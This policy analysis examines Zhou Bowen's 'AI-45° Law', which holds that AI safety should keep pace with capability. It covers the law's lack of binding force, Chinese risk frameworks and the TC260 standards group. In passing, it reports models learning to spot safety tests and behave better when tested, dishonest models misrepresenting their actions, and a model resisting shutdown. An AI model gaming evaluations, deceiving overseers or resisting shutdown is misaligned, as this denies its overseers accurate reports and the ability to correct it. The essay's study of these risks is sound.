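*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in the third quarter of 2025, only 40% of models scored above 80 for the strength of their safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families were consistently above 80. Honesty scores were lower, with just four models above 80 and 30% of models below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent what it can do or what it has done.

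These figures support Zhou's complaint that safety is inadequate, and they show that some developers do much better than others. They cover only one quarter, so they cannot show whether safety is catching up with capability. Repeating the same tests could show whether safety was improving, but comparing that improvement with gains in capability would still require common units.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries back, warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, according to Fattahi's (2026) summary. The report also found that models were learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. If they behave better when they recognise a test, a developer's safety scores could climb towards the 45° line without its models becoming any safer.

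## Does the law bind anyone, and how has the slogan been used since?

The AI-45° Law binds nobody. Zhou attached no deadline or penalty to it, and no official Chinese standard or rule appears to have adopted the 45° ratio. His laboratory later published a risk framework with firmer conditions, but that framework is guidance for AI developers in general. Officials and state media have praised the slogan, and Zhou now chairs the working group that drafts China's AI safety standards.

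### When safety falls behind

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model that is far more capable than its last one but only slightly safer. Under Zhou's law, it should bring safety back in line with capability over the long run. It could hold back its next model, move researchers and computing power to safety work, or carry on as before and promise to catch up later. The law allows all three, because Zhou permits short-term swings and his co-authors made strict adherence optional. Even the 2025 risk report from Zhou's own laboratory describes the law only as an assumption that capability and safety "should ideally be synchronized".

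Some developers may already be in this position. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. If that means safety has fallen further behind, the law gives those developers a direction to move in but no reason to delay any particular release.

In a frontier safety framework, by contrast, a developer makes conditional promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". In METR's bioweapons example, outsiders could ask whether the model could guide someone through making a weapon, and whether the company released it without the promised safeguards. They cannot catch a laboratory breaking the 45° law in this way, because a laboratory that is behind this year can always say it will catch up.

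METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their shared elements include capability thresholds, security against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and safeguards on how models are used.

These policies are voluntary too. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, they differ in how often developers test their models, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether the strongest measure is to pause development or to delete a model's weights. Several developers also revised their policies in 2025, so a company can change a commitment before it has to act on it. Outsiders can see such a change and object to it, which is an advantage over the 45° line.

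With a separate threshold for each danger, a developer also cannot offset one against another, for example by using good protection against bioweapons to excuse a model that resists shutdown. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On Zhou's single safety axis, the improvement could hide the stagnation and leave a developer close to the 45° line.

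Yang and colleagues provided for some of this with their yellow lines, which trigger stricter testing. Zhou went a little further at WAIC in July 2025 by proposing a five-level scale that matches safety standards to levels of AGI. Concordia AI cites Level 4, the "Architect", which can outperform 99% of human experts in many fields and should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep it safe. The scale has the if-then form of a frontier safety framework, but it is hard to imagine a test that would show whether a system has such capabilities.

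The red lines are more likely to become binding than the 45° slope, because governments could write specific prohibitions into a treaty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 300 prominent figures urged a binding international agreement by the end of 2026.

### The laboratory's own framework

The risk framework that the laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 is much closer to a conditional commitment. It advises developers to suspend the development or use of any model in the red zone, though this is advice rather than a promise by the laboratory. Concordia AI describes the framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a paper on how China could manage severe AI risks, describes it as an exemplar for others to adopt, and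 writes that crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions on development or release. Neither account mentions a promise by the laboratory to halt or delay its own models. In its published tests, the laboratory found no model in the red zone, so it did not have to decide whether to halt one.

The two organisations have since produced a second version, Framework 2.0. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI added a companion for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Tse and colleagues explain that a developer using Framework 2.0 would manage a yellow-zone model by checking who its users are, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where it is used. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this, and users can remove many current safeguards with a small amount of further training.

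Tse and colleagues therefore recommend restricting or staging the release of yellow-zone models and suspending the release of red-zone ones. A developer that discovers the danger only after publishing a model's weights cannot recall them.

This creates a problem for the flexibility in Zhou's law. A company that runs a model on its own servers can release it a little early and improve the safeguards a month later. But if a company publishes the weights, the unsafe version stays in circulation even after a safer one is released. Open-weight models therefore need adequate safety on the day of release, not just balance over the long run.

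### What the laboratory has done

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for Chinese institutions doing similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. It found that Shanghai AI Laboratory aimed mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs, and that safety was not its stated focus.

The study nevertheless recommended the laboratory as a partner for technical research and evaluations. Its reasons included OpenCompass, the laboratory's widely used platform for testing models, and SALAD-Bench, a set of tests for dangers such as toxic content and help with weapons. Its description of the laboratory's aims may now be out of date, since the study came out nine months before the laboratory announced SafeWork.

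Even so, the laboratory continues to work on capability. It develops the Intern (书生) models, and at WAIC in July 2026 it launched 书生·端砚, an upgraded Intern platform meant to take scientists from a hypothesis to a physical experiment. In the interview that 范 and 江 reported, Zhou said committees chosen by the laboratory's young researchers help set research directions and allocate resources. 范 and 江 mention no fixed share of resources for safety and no rule for moving resources to it when it falls behind.

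Logogram provides the strongest evidence in Zhou's favour. Elmgren judges that Zhou is "generally putting his money where his mouth is" by supporting a large and capable group of safety researchers, and credits the laboratory with much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities. Elmgren considers much of SafeWork, apart from SafeWork-R1, less relevant to the major risks of frontier systems because it concerns checking AI-written code, reducing false answers and using computing power efficiently.

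The laboratory has also begun to work on defences. For their February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues developed a system that automatically finds and repairs software vulnerabilities by setting an attacking side against a defending side.

This shows that Zhou spends money on safety, but not that the laboratory follows his law. Logogram gives no figures for how the laboratory divides its budget, and a safety group that is large by Chinese standards could still be small beside the laboratory's work on capability. The law also requires safety results, rather than spending, to keep pace with capability.

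Better evidence would be a finished Intern model that the laboratory delayed or withheld because it was not safe enough. Logogram, TIME's profile of Zhou and Concordia AI's report on the 2025 WAIC mention no such case. There may still have been one, since a laboratory can postpone a release without announcing it or giving the reason, but outsiders know of no example of Zhou's laboratory giving up capability for safety.

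The clearest Chinese example of such restraint comes from Z.AI. According to Tse and colleagues, the company released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing the danger of misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then other users gained access, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI employees helped write this account, so it is partly a company's description of its own good conduct. Still, outsiders can observe a delay in publishing weights, unlike a position on Zhou's graph.

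### The companies outside its reach

A co-author of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, writing separately in a personal capacity, does not count Shanghai AI Laboratory as a frontier developer. On this view, the laboratory's detailed safety framework does nothing to restrain the companies that build China's most capable models. In late 2025 the co-author found that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek had released the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing. METR's list of 12 companies includes no Chinese company either.

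The objection is strong, though it has weakened a little since. Z.AI has co-written a framework and staged a release, so at least one Chinese developer has taken up part of the approach. By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had also signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, which cover matters such as safety teams, testing and data security. Concordia AI found the companies' published accounts of their practices fairly generic, and its summary of the commitments includes no requirement for safety to match capability.

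Zhou's own complaint about late guardrails, which Trivium China reported in June 2026, supports the objection. He would have had little reason to complain two years after proposing his law if most companies had been following it.

The laboratory has some influence over companies. According to Xinhua Silk Road, it had run safety evaluations on nearly a hundred large models by August 2025 and given safety training to more than 200 important companies in Shanghai. It also led the creation of a centre for evaluating medical AI, with more than 30 hospitals taking part. These services can reveal faults and teach companies to fix them, but they do not give Zhou the power to stop a company that ignores the results.

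Only the government can impose binding rules on companies. The co-author argues that it could require them to write and follow frontier safety frameworks, since regulators already enforce demanding rules on political content, including extensive testing before release.

### From slogan to standards committee

Official interest in the law became public in July 2025. Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, spoke at WAIC's first plenary session on safety. Concordia AI reports that Huo presented the "45-degree law" as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. This was notable praise from a planning official, but Huo did not announce a policy.

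The following month, Xinhua Silk Road promoted the law more heavily in a feature, calling the associated safety work a "Chinese solution" and connecting the law with an "Oriental philosophy" of dynamic balance. It reported that Zhou had presented his laboratory's safety work at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice in September 2024, and that his colleague Lu Chaochao had presented the law in Singapore in April 2025. It also claimed positive responses from the international community, but named no foreign government, company or scientist that had adopted the law. Tsinghua University similarly claims, in its entry for the laboratory's 2025 risk report, that international AI safety institutions have "adopted" the report, without naming any.

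Zhou gained more practical influence in March 2026, when TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards, made him chair of its new AI safety working group, WG9. *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, lists vice-chairs from four other bodies, including the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's test results.

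SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, a European report on Chinese standards, says the group has 89 member organisations and that its task is to survey existing standards, propose a framework for new ones and develop them. By May, the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

Zhou could in principle use this position to turn his law into a standard. But the priorities TC260 published in April 2026 suggest more conventional work and include no ratio of safety to capability. They are to grade the security of AI applications, assess how mature a system's security is, and write standards for AI agents, guardrails, data protection and services that imitate people.

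Zhou himself changed the image in July 2026, when he compared development and safety to a mountain climb while launching a science platform that is part of a laboratory programme named after Mount Everest.

Zhou said that climbers should neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety, which repeats the lower and upper limits set in the 2024 speech. His demand for firm footing at every step is stricter than the original law, which lets safety lag for a while as long as it catches up. A climber whose footing is sound only on average will fall, so the image, taken literally, is closer to a frontier safety framework, in which a developer checks that the next step is safe before taking it. But mountaineers also wait out storms and sometimes turn back, and Zhou's warning against standing still does not make clear when a developer should do the same.

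He made a similar point in August, when he told TIME that "safety is not a brake on AI innovation" but part of the infrastructure that brings it into the real world. According to TIME, he also said that bodies like his are not designed to halt AI development. That is a fair description of a standards committee, but it fits less well with his laboratory's risk framework, where a suspension in the red zone is plainly a brake. The remark also makes safety more acceptable to companies and officials who fear delay, which may be why he phrased it that way.

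In September 2026, TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a new edition of its general guidance on AI risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described the previous edition as the joint work of many of China's leading experts, guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. The new edition warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself and that its progress might escape human control. Its statement of principles gives development and safety equal weight (并重), which resembles Zhou's law, but the same sentence makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and mentions no ratio.

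A legal scholar's explanation of the document departs even further from a fixed slope. In a Chinese television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law favoured a "dynamic balance" between safety and innovation, with stronger safeguards where the risk is high and lighter ones where it is low, and rejected the search for a static balance point. Like METR's thresholds, this approach ties safeguards to danger rather than general capability.

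Wen also pointed out that the guidance is not mandatory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The 45° line could bind companies indirectly in the same way, but WG9 would first have to write it into a standard and decide how to measure both axes.
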